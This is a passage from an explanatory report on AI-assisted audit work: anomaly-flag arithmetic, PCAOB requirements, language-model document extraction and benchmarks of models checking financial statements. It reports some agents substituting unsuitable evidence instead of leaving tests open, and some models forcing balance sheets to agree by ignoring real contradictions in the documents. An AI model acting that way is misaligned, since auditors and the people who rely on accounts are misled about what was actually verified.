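| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 272 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 47 |

Perfect recall would add only ten true flags and two and a half hours of work. But the usual way to raise recall is to lower the flagging threshold, which also adds false flags.

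The same arithmetic gives an idea of how the published results might carry over to the million-entry ledger. Mistral 8B wrongly flagged 12 of 4,950 normal entries, or 0.24%. At that rate it would raise about 2,400 false flags in the ledger, and following up all its flags would take 630 hours. Its precision would fall from 80% to 4%, although the model would be no worse. The isolation forest with the rules' results had a false positive rate of 3.7%, which would mean about 37,000 false flags and more than 9,000 hours of follow-up.

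A vendor's precision figure applies only to ledgers with the same share of errors as the test data, so a firm comparing tools should ask vendors for the false positive rate and work out the precision itself.

### Grouping and ranking the flags

Suppose a detector flags 600 of the wholesaler's 200,000 journal entries. The auditor should first consider whether that number makes sense. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) describes how auditors form an expectation about the data before they run a tool. If the result doesn't match the expectation, they check whether they misunderstood the business, set the tool up badly or gave it poor data. They may then refine the settings and run the tool again.

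The IAASB lists three improper reasons for changing the settings: to reduce work, to match last year's number of flags, and to hide the effect of data the auditor knows is poor. An auditor who is short of time should change the audit plan instead, and one with poor data should fix the data first.

Most of the flags fall into two groups. The wholesaler opened a warehouse in June, and 420 of the flags are on ordinary entries that use the new warehouse's account codes. Another 110 are on small differences between invoices and payments in foreign currency. The other 70 have nothing in common.

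For the first two groups, the auditor can test a shared explanation on a random sample. If the auditor samples 59 of the 420 warehouse entries and the explanation holds for all 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 19 of the 420 have a different one. Whether this is good enough depends on how large those 19 could be, so the auditor should take out the largest entries and examine each one. Suppose the auditor also samples 40 of the currency differences and examines all 70 remaining flags. The auditor then follows up 169 entries instead of 600, which takes about 42 hours instead of 150.

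Grouping works only if the entries really are alike. A manager could try to hide a false sale by giving it the new warehouse's codes, and the auditor might then accept it as part of the group. Splitting the group by user and by manual or automatic posting makes this harder.

If too many flags remain, the auditor must decide which to examine first. Ranking by the detector's score alone can produce a list like the one above, with 96 anomalies of one kind. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev propose judging a list by how fairly it covers different kinds of anomaly. With 100 reviews and five kinds, up to 20 hits of each kind count towards the score. By this measure, the autoencoder's list from the largest ledger scored at most 0.23 out of 1, while the nearest-neighbour list scored at least 0.28 with a third as many hits.

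An audit team can apply the same idea without knowing which flags are real. It can keep a separate ranked list for each risk, such as late postings, unusual account pairs and large manual entries, and follow up the entries at the top of each. If one risk matters more on a particular audit, the team can check more entries from that list.

Some tools learn from the auditor's decisions and rerank the remaining entries. In a simulation on the public ledger, this raised the number of anomalies in the first 100 reviews from 40 to 68. But the auditor saw an average of only 3.0 of the eight kinds of anomaly, up from 2.7, because the tool had learned to find more of the kinds the auditor had already confirmed. A firm that uses such a tool could reserve some reviews for entries unlike any the team has examined.

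### Investigating a flag and adding up the errors

One of the 70 remaining flags is a £380,000 sale dated 30 December, which the finance director entered by hand late in the evening of 4 January. When asked, the director says an invoice went out late. According to the PCAOB, an enquiry alone does not provide enough evidence for a conclusion, so the auditor also needs the order, the carrier's delivery record and the customer's payment. If the carrier collected the goods on 3 January, the sale belongs to the next year, and the accounts overstate sales by the full amount.

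The auditor should look for evidence against the explanation as well as for it. The revised ISA 240 requires this, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). In this case, the auditor might search for other entries by the finance director, other manual sales in early January, and credit notes that later cancelled a December sale. The detector may have scored some of these as normal.

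The auditor then adds up the errors found in the follow-up. Suppose three of the 70 entries overstate sales by £420,000 in total. The 110 currency differences come to £1.1 million, and the sample of 40, worth £400,000, contains £4,000 of overstatement, or 1%. Because the sample was random, the auditor can apply this rate to the whole group, which gives £11,000. The likely total is £431,000, plus an allowance for sampling risk. The auditor cannot project any of these figures onto the 199,400 entries that the tool did not flag.

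The auditor cannot dismiss the entry just because the total is below the £1 million that the auditor can tolerate for sales. If the finance director knew the date the goods left, the entry is a fraud by someone who can override the controls, and the auditor may have to reconsider the director's other explanations. Even an honest mistake of this size suggests that nobody reviews manual entries.

The auditor also has to record why the team dismissed each of the other flags. A useful note gives the reason for the flag, the evidence the auditor examined and why that evidence removed the concern, rather than just "Reviewed, no issue." For a group of flags, the note should also explain what they have in common and how the auditor chose the sample. If the carrier's records later turn out to be unreliable, the team can then find and reopen every flag it dismissed because of them. The team should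 also record any change to the tool's settings, with the number of flags before and after.

### What the PCAOB requires

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) set out what auditors of companies listed in the United States must do with flagged items. The amendments belong to the same package as the rule on external information described in the previous section and took effect at the same time. PCAOB inspectors had found that some auditors did not properly evaluate the items their software identified.

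Three new paragraphs in AS 2301, the standard on responding to risks, cover tests of details. Paragraph .48 defines these tests as applying suitable procedures to each item selected, for instance to its date, amount or contract terms. The definition matters because auditors must perform tests of details for significant risks, including fraud risks, and can't rely on analytical procedures alone, even with sophisticated software.

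Under paragraph .49, investigating the identified items is part of the auditor's response to the risk. The auditor has to determine whether the items, alone or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB leaves the extent of the work to the auditor's judgement. It allows the auditor to group items in some cases, such as invoices and payments that differ only because of exchange rates, in line with the customers' contracts, but does not consider grouping suitable for unrelated items.

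Under paragraph .50, auditors who select specific items must consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items in the account contain a material misstatement. If there is, they must test those items too. For the wholesaler, following up the 600 flags properly would not be enough if the other 199,400 entries could still contain a material misstatement.

The amendments also add a sentence to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, requiring an auditor who uses one procedure for more than one purpose to achieve each objective. Suppose a tool analyses all of a company's purchases. It may show a jump in payments to new suppliers, which helps the auditor assess risk. It may also match each payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the purchases took place. If the company's order data are incomplete, the analysis may still be good enough for assessing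 risk, but the auditor needs another test for the purchases.

The PCAOB's first draft would have required auditors to design the procedure for every purpose it would serve. Several audit firms and others objected that auditors often discover a second use for an analysis after running it, and the PCAOB dropped that wording. Auditors can therefore use a risk-screening result later as evidence about an account, if it meets that second objective. An anomaly score rarely does so by itself, because it does not compare the entry with anything outside the ledger.

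The amendments do not deal specifically with AI, but their requirements depend on what the auditor does with the items, so it makes little difference whether a rule or a neural network selected them. Internationally, the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) still lists work on clarifying what auditors should consider when they use technology to perform procedures.

### Does checking every entry replace sampling?

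Screening every entry works better than sampling for an error like the single invented sale of £100,000, which the wholesaler's sample had only a 30% chance of including. A detector with 90% recall for such entries would have a 90% chance of flagging it.

But that assumes the false sale looks unusual. Suppose a sales manager invents 40 sales of £40,000 each to regular customers. The usual clerk posts them on ordinary weekdays, to the usual accounts and with the usual descriptions. Together they overstate sales by £1.6 million, well above the tolerable £1 million. If the detector flags 1% of normal entries and treats these the same way, there is a 67% chance that it flags none of the 40.

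Each of these sales has a 12% chance of selection in the monetary unit sample, and the chance that at least one is selected is about 99%. The auditor would then look for the carrier's delivery record and the customer's payment. How normal the entry looks doesn't affect its chance of selection and has little effect on the test result.

Screening is better at finding a few unusual entries, while sampling is better at finding errors in ordinary-looking entries that add up to a large total. Neither is much help in finding a sale that nobody recorded.

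A stronger full-population test compares each entry with independent evidence. If the auditor can match every sale to a carrier's delivery record and a bank receipt, and both sets of data are reliable, the auditor may have little reason to also test a sample to check that the sales occurred. Several commenters on the PCAOB's proposal asked whether such a test would be sufficient if it found no exceptions. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer, but it gave the example of a test that matches quantities invoiced with quantities shipped, using the company's own data. Even if that test finds no exceptions, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts from outside the company.

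Similarly, under the IAASB's 2023 guidance, the tool's result doesn't require the auditor to follow up items it did not flag, but the auditor still needs enough evidence about the whole population, which may come from other tests. The auditor also still has to set performance materiality, an amount below overall materiality that leaves room for undetected errors, because a tool may cover every entry but only some of the assertions.

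Screening can still reduce the sample size. The wholesaler's auditor needed 116 items to keep detection risk at 10%. If screening and follow-up would miss a material misstatement half the time, independently of the sample, the sample alone could have a detection risk of 20%, and 81 items would be enough. To justify the reduction, the firm needs to know how often the tool misses misstatements, including those that look normal. The studies of planted anomalies can't provide that rate because the researchers deliberately made nearly all of their anomalies unusual.

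## Reading invoices, contracts and minutes with language models

After a detector flags a sale or the auditor selects it in a sample, the auditor still has to find out whether the sale took place and whether the company recorded the right amount in the right year. The evidence is in orders, delivery notes, invoices and contracts, which every business lays out differently. Language models handle this variety much better than fixed rules do, though they also make mistakes.

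### Testing one sale

Suppose the wholesaler's ledger contains a £12,000 sale of 500 cases of olive oil, dated 30 December. A tool could test it like this:

| Step | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract fields | Language model | Reads the order number, goods, quantity, price and date on each document |
| Standardise | Code | Converts "30 Dec" and "30/12" to the same format |
| Match descriptions | Language model | Links "EVOO 5L ×4" on the delivery note to "olive oil, case of four" on the invoice |
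| Compare with the ledger | Code | Finds 500 cases invoiced but 460 delivered, a difference of 40 × £24 = £960 |
| Explain the difference | Language model | Finds a second delivery note for 40 cases, dated 4 January |
| Conclude | Auditor | Moves £960 of sales to the next year |

If the second delivery note had been missing from the file, the model might still have suggested a split delivery, because that is a common reason for such a gap. Without a supporting document, the auditor can use the suggestion only to decide what to look for.

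The FRC recommends giving language models computational tools because the models are often weak at calculation. The strongest models now make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, but code is still better for comparing dates and amounts because it gives the same answer every time and a reviewer can read the rule it applies. Even a perfect match shows only that the documents agree, so it doesn't rule out forgery.

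In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) divided the work in a similar way. Their model read the balance, minimum payment and due date on 500 credit card statements, and code compared these with the card issuer's records. The code found six differences, and auditors confirmed all six.

The researchers checked the extraction by hand on only 20 statements. Even a perfect result on 20 would not rule out errors in up to 14% of statements. The comparison with the issuer's records is stronger evidence, because a misread balance would almost certainly have disagreed with those records and produced a false alarm, and there were none among 1,500 fields. However, the statements were an easy test because they were mostly digital files from one issuer with one layout.

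Invoices from many suppliers are harder to read. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a commercial extraction tool read 94% of fields correctly, and 91% of line-item fields. If a test needs ten fields and each independently has a 94% chance of being right, only 54% of invoices will have all ten right. Most of the mistakes will show up as differences that somebody has to investigate, so poor extraction often wastes time before it makes the results less accurate.

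### Scoring contracts for risk

Contracts can contain terms that affect revenue but don't appear on invoices. If customers can return goods for a refund, for example, the company may not be able to record the whole price as revenue yet. The FRC's contract example, introduced earlier as a fixed workflow, uses a language model to select contracts for an auditor to test.

The tool first splits each contract into numbered passages. The model then extracts the passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are either present or absent, such as a refund clause, a bonus or a contract length above a set limit. Others need judgement, and the model gets a separate prompt with its own criteria for each one. It may have to judge whether the contract contains several distinct promises, whether the customer gains control of the goods or services gradually, or how much of an uncertain payment the company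 can count. The tool can look up the firm's accounting guidance to help with these questions.

Code then adds up the points. The FRC gives no weights, so the ones below are invented, with a threshold of 7:

| Indicator | Points available | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund clause | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bonus or contingent payment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Term over three years | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
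| Several distinct promises | 0–3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Control passes gradually | 0–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain payment | 0–3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **10** | **2** | **6** |

The auditor would test contract A, under which the wholesaler supplies, installs and maintains refrigerated cabinets. If the model overlooked the refund clause, A would still score 8. If it also overlooked the bonus, A would score 6 and nobody would test it. Contract C misses the threshold by one point, so a slightly different judgement about any of its terms would change the result.

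In the FRC's example, technical specialists set the weights based on their experience of which terms lead to misstated revenue. The certification team then checks whether sensible combinations of indicators exceed the threshold. The auditor can see which indicators contributed to each selected contract's score and choose tests accordingly. For contract A, the tests might include checking when the installation finished and how the company divided the price between the cabinets and the maintenance.

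### How many risky contracts the tool misses

Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 sales contracts, and 80 of them carry a higher risk of misstated revenue. With perfect extraction, the score would put 90% of the 80 above the threshold. But the model extracts the terms well enough for only 95% of them:

contracts caught = 80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 68

The tool misses about 12, eight because of the scoring and about four because of extraction. With a perfect language model, it would still miss eight, so the firm would gain more from better scoring weights or a lower threshold.

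This calculation assumes that extraction fails equally often on all contracts. But unusual wording may make a contract both riskier and harder to read. A firm that measures 95% across all its test contracts could therefore have a lower rate on the 80 that matter.

Extraction accuracy also varies by clause. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tested six models on 24 contracts and reported F1 scores, which combine recall and precision and equal 1 for a perfect result. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.96 on clauses about transferring the contract to someone else, but only between 0.60 and 0.80 on clauses about the consequences of termination, which may include refunds. The best model also differed from clause to clause. The exact scores are uncertain with so few contracts, but a firm should still test each indicator separately instead of relying on an average.

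A lower threshold would catch more risky contracts but require more testing. Suppose the tool selects 150 contracts at a threshold of 7 and 310 at a threshold of 6. If the lower threshold raises the share that the score would catch from 90% to 96%, the tool finds about 73 of the 80 risky contracts instead of 68. The auditor tests 160 more contracts to find five more risky ones, or 32 for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the contracts and on what other audit work covers revenue.

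### What the tested contracts say about the rest

Suppose the auditor tests the 150 selected contracts and finds misstated revenue in 15, or 10%. As with flagged invoices, the auditor can't apply this rate to the other 850 contracts. Doing so would give an estimate of 85 more misstatements, which is probably far too high.

The FRC calls the selected contracts a sample, which could mislead readers who know the word's statistical meaning. In *Audit Sampling*, an article from Singapore's accountancy body, Ang (2013) explains that choosing unusual or high-value items is not audit sampling and provides no evidence about the items left out.

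The auditor could test a random sample of the other 850 contracts. If a sample of 59 contains no misstatement, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 850 contain one. The auditor might also rely on other tests of revenue. The FRC warns that auditors may wrongly believe they have no responsibility for the contracts below the threshold. If tests of the selected contracts reveal a risky term that the score ignores, the auditor should search for it in the others too.

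### Why the auditor still reads the minutes

The FRC's other example is a tool that summarises board minutes. Auditors read the minutes early in the audit to learn about lawsuits, planned closures, new loans and other matters that could affect the accounts.

The tool numbers the passages in the minutes, then uses separate prompts to summarise each meeting, look for themes across all the meetings, and combine the results. Looking for themes matters because an issue can develop over several meetings. The March minutes might mention a complaint about contaminated oil, the June minutes some legal advice, and the September minutes a letter to the insurer. None of these looks serious alone, but together they suggest a claim for which the company may need to record a liability.

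The prompts tell the model to include matters whose relevance is unclear, but nothing that isn't in the minutes. The auditor still has to read the minutes and check the summary against them. The auditor looks more closely at the cited passages when a point conflicts with what the team knows about the company or could change the team's risk assessment.

In the contract example, the auditor checks only that the overall result fits what the team knows about the company, and deals with any questions the tool flags. Nobody reviews the classification of each contract.

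This difference makes sense because a year's minutes might take an afternoon to read, while reading 1,000 contracts could take weeks and would leave little reason to use the tool. A lawsuit missed in the minutes could also leave a gap in the plan for the whole audit. An auditor tests every selected contract by hand, so selecting one by mistake only wastes time. Leaving out a risky contract is the more serious error, but the firm can estimate how often the tool does this before releasing it.

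The FRC would also accept more faults in the summaries, because a person reads the minutes. The contract tool has no such check, so its performance in certification is a good guide to its performance on real audits, and the firm has to account for the expected misses when it sets the threshold.

### Recognising the model's mistakes

The main types of language-model error leave different signs:

| Error | Example | Sign |
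|---|---|---|
| Omission | The board guarantees a sister company's £2 million loan, but the summary doesn't mention it | No part of the summary cites that passage |
| Distortion | The board discusses closing a warehouse, and the summary reports a decision to close it | The cited passage is weaker than the summary |
| Invention | The model gives a signature date for an unsigned delivery note | The date appears nowhere in the document |
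| Faulty reasoning | A contract ends in September, but the model concludes that it covered the whole year | The extracted dates are right but don't support the conclusion |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the output contains no trace of what was left out. To find them, the auditor has to start from the document and check the output against it, just as a test for unrecorded sales starts from the shipping log.

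*Use of large language models (LLMs) in auditing* (Graczyk, Majek and Modzelewski, 2025) tested five models on documents from past audits of a household appliance company and found several of these errors. ChatGPT accepted a contract that covered only part of the period under audit. ChatGPT and Llama both mistook a supplier's signature for the customer's. Some models rejected deliveries because the customer hadn't signed the delivery note, even though a screenshot from the customer's system confirmed the delivery.

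Models can also be more cautious than the auditors who label the test data. Gemini rejected three contracts that renewed automatically, because nothing showed whether either side had ended them. The researchers counted this as an error and told the models to treat such contracts as valid. But a renewal clause doesn't prove that a contract was still running, so a firm that adopts this instruction needs other evidence, such as invoices and payments after the renewal date.

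### Citations, separate prompts and escalation

Both of the FRC's example tools number the passages before the model reads them, and the prompts require the model to cite those numbers. The FRC expects a model to be less likely to fabricate information if it must give a source. The numbers also let the auditor go straight to the cited passage.

Code can do some of the checking. It can reject a citation to passage 212 in a document with 180 passages, and confirm that a quoted amount appears in the passage cited. It can also list every passage the summary doesn't cite, so the auditor can quickly look for omissions. But a valid citation doesn't show that the summary reflects the passage accurately, or that it accounts for an exception that appears 20 pages after the clause.

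Using separate prompts for extraction and judgement lets testers tell whether a model missed a clause or misjudged it. If they use a single prompt to find risky refund terms, a clause may be missing from the output because the model overlooked it or because the model found it and decided it was harmless. With separate prompts, the model first extracts every refund clause and then evaluates them, so testers can measure each step on its own.

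Referring items to a person, as the contract tool described earlier does, helps only if the model's confidence scores are lower where errors are more likely. In Vasudevan and Natarajan's test, the average confidence score was 0.78, and 0.68 for due dates, although nearly all the extracted values that the auditors checked were right. A firm that sent every field scoring below 0.8 to a person would probably have reviewed most of the due dates for almost no benefit. Before choosing a cut-off, a firm should compare confidence scores with actual errors.

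Another approach is to give the same document to several models and escalate only when they disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), a study of loan conditions in US annual reports, argues that models can agree on a wrong answer when they are all missing the same information. For example, if the tool didn't retrieve a side letter that gives a customer the right to a refund, every model will answer that there is no refund. A firm that relies on agreement should still have people check some of the answers the models agree on.

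Some escalations shouldn't depend on a model's confidence. Code can stop the test when a page is missing, a required field is blank or the dates conflict. The prompt should also allow "not found" as an answer, so the model doesn't have to pass or fail an item when it lacks the evidence.

### Accuracy on audit documents

Graczyk and colleagues tested language models on 167 items from eight audit tests, including contracts, delivery notes, invoices and payroll changes. They compared the models' answers with the original audit team's, then rewrote the prompts to fix the errors and ran the same items again.

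| Model | Items it could not process | Correct at first | Correct with new prompts | Faulty items passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 123 | 127 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0 | 161 | 167 | 0 |
| Copilot | 6 | 153 | 160 | 1 |
| Llama | 40 | 124 | 127 | 1 |
| Claude | 10 | 153 | 157 | 2 |

Gemini's perfect second score shows that the new prompts fixed its known errors, but it could still make errors on new items. One of the new instructions told the models where to find a signature in a particular document. The study also gives ChatGPT a reliability of 89%, because it wrongly passed 19 of 167 items. But ChatGPT could only make this error on faulty items, and most of the 167 may have been correct. If 40 were faulty, ChatGPT missed almost half of them.

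These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the study treats the auditors' answers as correct, so it doesn't compare the models with people. Auditors make mistakes too. In Japson's comparison, those who matched documents by hand found 50% of the exceptions and made 75 data-entry errors, while the AI tool found all the exceptions. However, the abstract doesn't give the number of exceptions, and the researchers developed the tool themselves. Vendors' claims have even less support. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Intelligence Test features* promises "accurate and efficient matching" of evidence to samples but gives no error rate.

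The most demanding test, which also uses newer models, is *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026). It had agents built on 11 models complete 45 working papers for six invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. Each agent attempted each working paper eight times. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers. A working paper passed only if it met all of its criteria, and there were about ten per paper on average.

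The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 96% of the criteria but passed only 69% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect from small error rates compounding, since ten independent checks that each succeed 96% of the time would all succeed about two thirds of the time. The model passed all eight attempts on 44% of the working papers.

The results differed greatly between areas of the audit. These are averages for all 11 models:

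| Working paper | Criteria met | Passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts payable | 96% | 68% |
| Cash | 95% | 56% |
| Revenue | 78% | 8% |
| Accounts receivable | 83% | 4% |

Auditors who examined the failures found that many came from the agents' choice of evidence rather than from misreading documents. Some agents checked receivables against a list of cash receipts that the company had prepared, although a bank statement was available. Others gave up when a summary of shipping dates lacked the detail they needed, even though the full shipping log contained it. When the evidence for a test was missing, agents tended to substitute other evidence instead of leaving the test open. For example, some agents that were asked to examine transactions after the year end used transactions from the year itself.

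An extraction test would not reveal any of these failures, because an agent can copy every figure correctly from the wrong document. Designers can prevent some of them by specifying which sources count as evidence for each audit test and having code reject all other sources.

The invented companies had tidier records than many real ones, and the grading excluded any part of a working paper affected by missing or faulty documents. Several researchers work for Modus Audit, an audit-software company that supported the study. Most of the models, however, ran at a medium reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 44% to 71% at its highest setting, so a firm that tests an agent at one setting can't assume the result will hold at another.

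## Checking the financial statements for errors and fraud

A working paper covers one area of the accounts, such as cash or revenue, but the auditor also has to check the financial statements that the company builds from all these areas. The wholesaler's accountants condense several hundred ledger accounts into a few dozen lines, often in a spreadsheet, and add late adjustments by hand, so a correct ledger can still lead to incorrect statements. The auditor traces each line back to the trial balance, checks that the statements agree with one another, and then considers whether the statements could mislead a reader even though the figures agree.

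### Figures that must agree

| Where | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Assets equal liabilities plus equity, and the lines in each group add up to its subtotal |
| Income statement | Revenue less expenses gives net profit, with correct subtotals along the way |
| Cash flow statement | Cash flows from operations, investing and financing add up to the year's change in cash |
| Income statement and cash flow statement | If the cash flow statement starts from net profit, it uses the same figure |
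| Cash flow statement and balance sheet | Both show the same closing cash |
| Income statement and balance sheet | Retained earnings (past profits kept in the company) rise by net profit less dividends, apart from items such as share buybacks |
| This year and last year | Opening balances equal last year's closing balances, unless the company has restated them |

Suppose the wholesaler's draft statements contain these figures:

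| Cash | £ million |
|---|---:|
| Opening balance | 1.8 |
| From operations | 2.9 |
| Investing | −1.6 |
| Financing | −0.7 |
| Closing balance in the cash flow statement | 2.4 |
| Closing balance on the balance sheet | 2.1 |
| Difference | 0.3 |

The cash flow statement adds up and the balance sheet balances, but they show different closing cash balances. The auditor finds that the wholesaler repaid £300,000 of a bank loan on 31 December and that the accountant left the repayment out of the cash flow statement. Including it changes the financing cash flow to −£1.0 million and reduces closing cash to £2.1 million.

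A broken link doesn't show which figure is wrong, and some differences are legitimate. For example, a company may count a bank overdraft as negative cash in one statement and as a liability in the other. A note should then explain the difference.

Many misstatements don't break the links between the financial statements, because double-entry bookkeeping carries them consistently through all three. The £380,000 sale that the finance director recorded too early raises receivables and profit by the same amount (ignoring tax and the cost of the goods). The extra profit goes into retained earnings, so the balance sheet still balances. In the cash flow statement, the higher profit and the higher receivables cancel out.

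### Fixed code and language models

Fixed code suits these checks because they consist of sums and comparisons. It can run hundreds of them in a second, though the programmer has to allow for rounding. In statements rounded to whole millions, three items of £10.4 million each appear as £10 million, but their total of £31.2 million appears as £31 million. Rounding alone can cause a difference of up to £1 million with three items, and a larger difference with more items.

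The harder part is knowing which lines belong in which sum. Companies use different names for the same line, combine small items and explain some differences only in the notes. A language model could match the labels, find a missing item in a note, or recognise that a subtotal includes amounts the statement doesn't list. It could also check the text against the figures and notice, for example, that the annual report describes debt as falling when the balance sheet shows a rise.

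### FinVerBench

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can tell consistent financial statements from inconsistent ones. The statements came from 43 large US companies in the S&P 500. These companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable tag to each number. Panda's program used the tags to collect an average of 37 lines per company, so the models received simplified statements with some lines missing.

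To create an error, the program raised or lowered one line by a set percentage, usually between 0.5% and 20%, and left the other lines unchanged. Some changes broke a sum within a statement, and others broke a link between two statements or two years. In a further group, the program changed a single figure by a chosen amount to test whether larger errors were easier to find.

The full collection has 1,985 cases, but Panda gave most of the models only 108. Panda excluded three of these from the results because the altered line was missing from the version given to the models. That left 105 cases, 43 clean and 62 with an error.

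Fourteen models completed the test. Panda excluded a fifteenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 40 of its 108 requests failed. A rule-based checker, written in ordinary code, processed the same cases:

| Model or tool | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based checker | 52% | 0% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 59% |
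| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 (each) | 100% | 100% | 59% |

Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged 95–100% of the clean statements, and seven of them flagged every statement. Flagging everything requires no analysis, but it catches all 62 errors, for a recall of 100%, and is right in 62 of 105 cases, for an accuracy of 59%. F1, which combines recall and precision, is also a poor guide, because flagging everything scores 74% while the rule-based checker, which raised no false alarms, scores 68%.

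The runs date from March and May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4, but nobody appears to have published FinVerBench results for them.

### Why correct statements looked wrong

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was right in 39 of them. For example, the model added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the simplified statement didn't list. A calculator would not have helped, because the mistake was assuming that the list was complete.

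The prompt encouraged this mistake. Its checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment add up to total assets. These sums don't have to match, because most large companies have other assets, such as prepaid expenses and goodwill. A model that applied the checklist literally would reject almost any large company's accounts. But the prompt also told the models to flag only genuine errors, so they had some reason to doubt that a $16.8 billion difference was an error when the company's accounts otherwise agreed.

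Panda wrote another version of the prompt that warns the model some lines may be missing, but has not published results for it, so the test can't separate the effect of a poor prompt from that of poor judgement. There is a little evidence that the prompt was not the only cause, since MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement under two prompts without the checklist.

Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms under the same prompt, but it was tested on only 43 clean statements, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, newer models from the same developer, flagged every statement. Panda calls the reason for Sonnet 4's better calibration an open question. A firm that certified a tool built on Sonnet 4 and then updated it to Sonnet 4.6 could have gone from no false alarms to one on every clean statement.

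The rule-based checker tested 15 relations. It caught all 24 errors in links between statements but only eight of the other 38, because most of those affected relations it did not test. When Panda tried 30 relations, including sums with missing lines, the checker caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, as the models had. With 15 relations, it had flagged no clean statements, partly because Panda chose clean statements that satisfied those relations.

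An auditor is in a better position than Panda's checker because the company can supply every line behind a subtotal. Code can then check all the sums, and a language model need only look into the unexplained differences. The auditor could ask the model to cite the note or ledger account that explains each difference, and to leave the difference open if it can't find one.

### How decimals gave the errors away

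Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on a flaw in the planted errors. The statements were in whole millions or thousands, but the program did not round the figures it changed. For instance, if it raised $532 million by 0.5%, the statement showed $534.66 million. Some of the model's explanations cited the odd decimals instead of a broken relation.

Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of each statement and ran the test again. Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79% (49 of the 62 errors), and it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3's recall fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick's didn't change. Panda has not published rounded results for the other models.

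The rounded score is the better estimate, but it may still overstate how well the models would do on real accounts, because each planted error changes one number and leaves the rest unchanged. The models may also have seen the original annual reports in training and remembered some of the correct figures.

### Checking statements against the underlying records

Missing lines matter less when the model can also see the transactions behind each figure. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on real statements from S&P 500 companies. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent transactions that added up to each line, then to plant errors in copies of the statements by deleting rows, adding false ones, changing amounts or moving items into the wrong category.

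Both models correctly judged whether each statement in the samples contained an error, but they were much worse at the other tasks. When a statement had one error, GPT-4 located it 74% of the time, and its first choice of accounting standard was right 26% of the time. To complete an audit, a model had to identify, locate and explain the error, cite the right standard and correct the statement. GPT-4 did all of this in only 4.1% of audits with one error and 3.0% of those with several. The researchers scored explanations and corrections by their similarity to a reference text, so a good answer in different words could fail. Both models are several generations old, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

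More recent models still make mistakes when they add up the figures themselves. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries and then the balance sheet. The best model got only 46% of the balance sheets exactly right.

The researchers then fed the models' journal entries into ordinary ledger code, which produced the balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's score rose from 7% to 47%. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 26 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5 and Grok-4.3 improved less. So in many cases the models had recorded the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrongly.

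The entries were also less reliable than these scores suggest. In one set of runs, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents, so an auditor who followed those citations would find no support for the entries.

In another experiment, the code showed each model where its balance sheet disagreed with its own entries and let it try again. Scores rose by 30 to 33 points in three model families. But some of the documents contradicted each other, and the models were supposed to report this instead of producing a balance sheet. With the feedback, the share of these contradictions that the smaller models identified fell by 13 to 52 percentage points. A firm that tells a model to make the figures agree should therefore check that it hasn't done so by ignoring a real contradiction in the documents.

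Code also did better than AI agents in a test on whole ledgers. For *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of invoices, journals and tax filings for invented Brazilian companies and planted errors in these records. They priced each missed error according to Brazilian tax penalties and each false alarm at 250 reais.

| Method | Cost with clean scans | Cost with noisy scans |
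|---|---:|---:|
| Best agent, built on GLM-Flash | R$5,699 | R$5,986 |
| Strong fixed rules with text recognition | R$108 | R$4,937 |

The rules lost most of their advantage on noisy scans because the text-recognition software could not read the pages. In a later round, the researchers used a vision model only to transcribe each page and left the checking to the rules. This cost less than letting an agent add its own findings to those from the rules. Adding the agent's findings had produced nine more correct flags and 123 more false ones.

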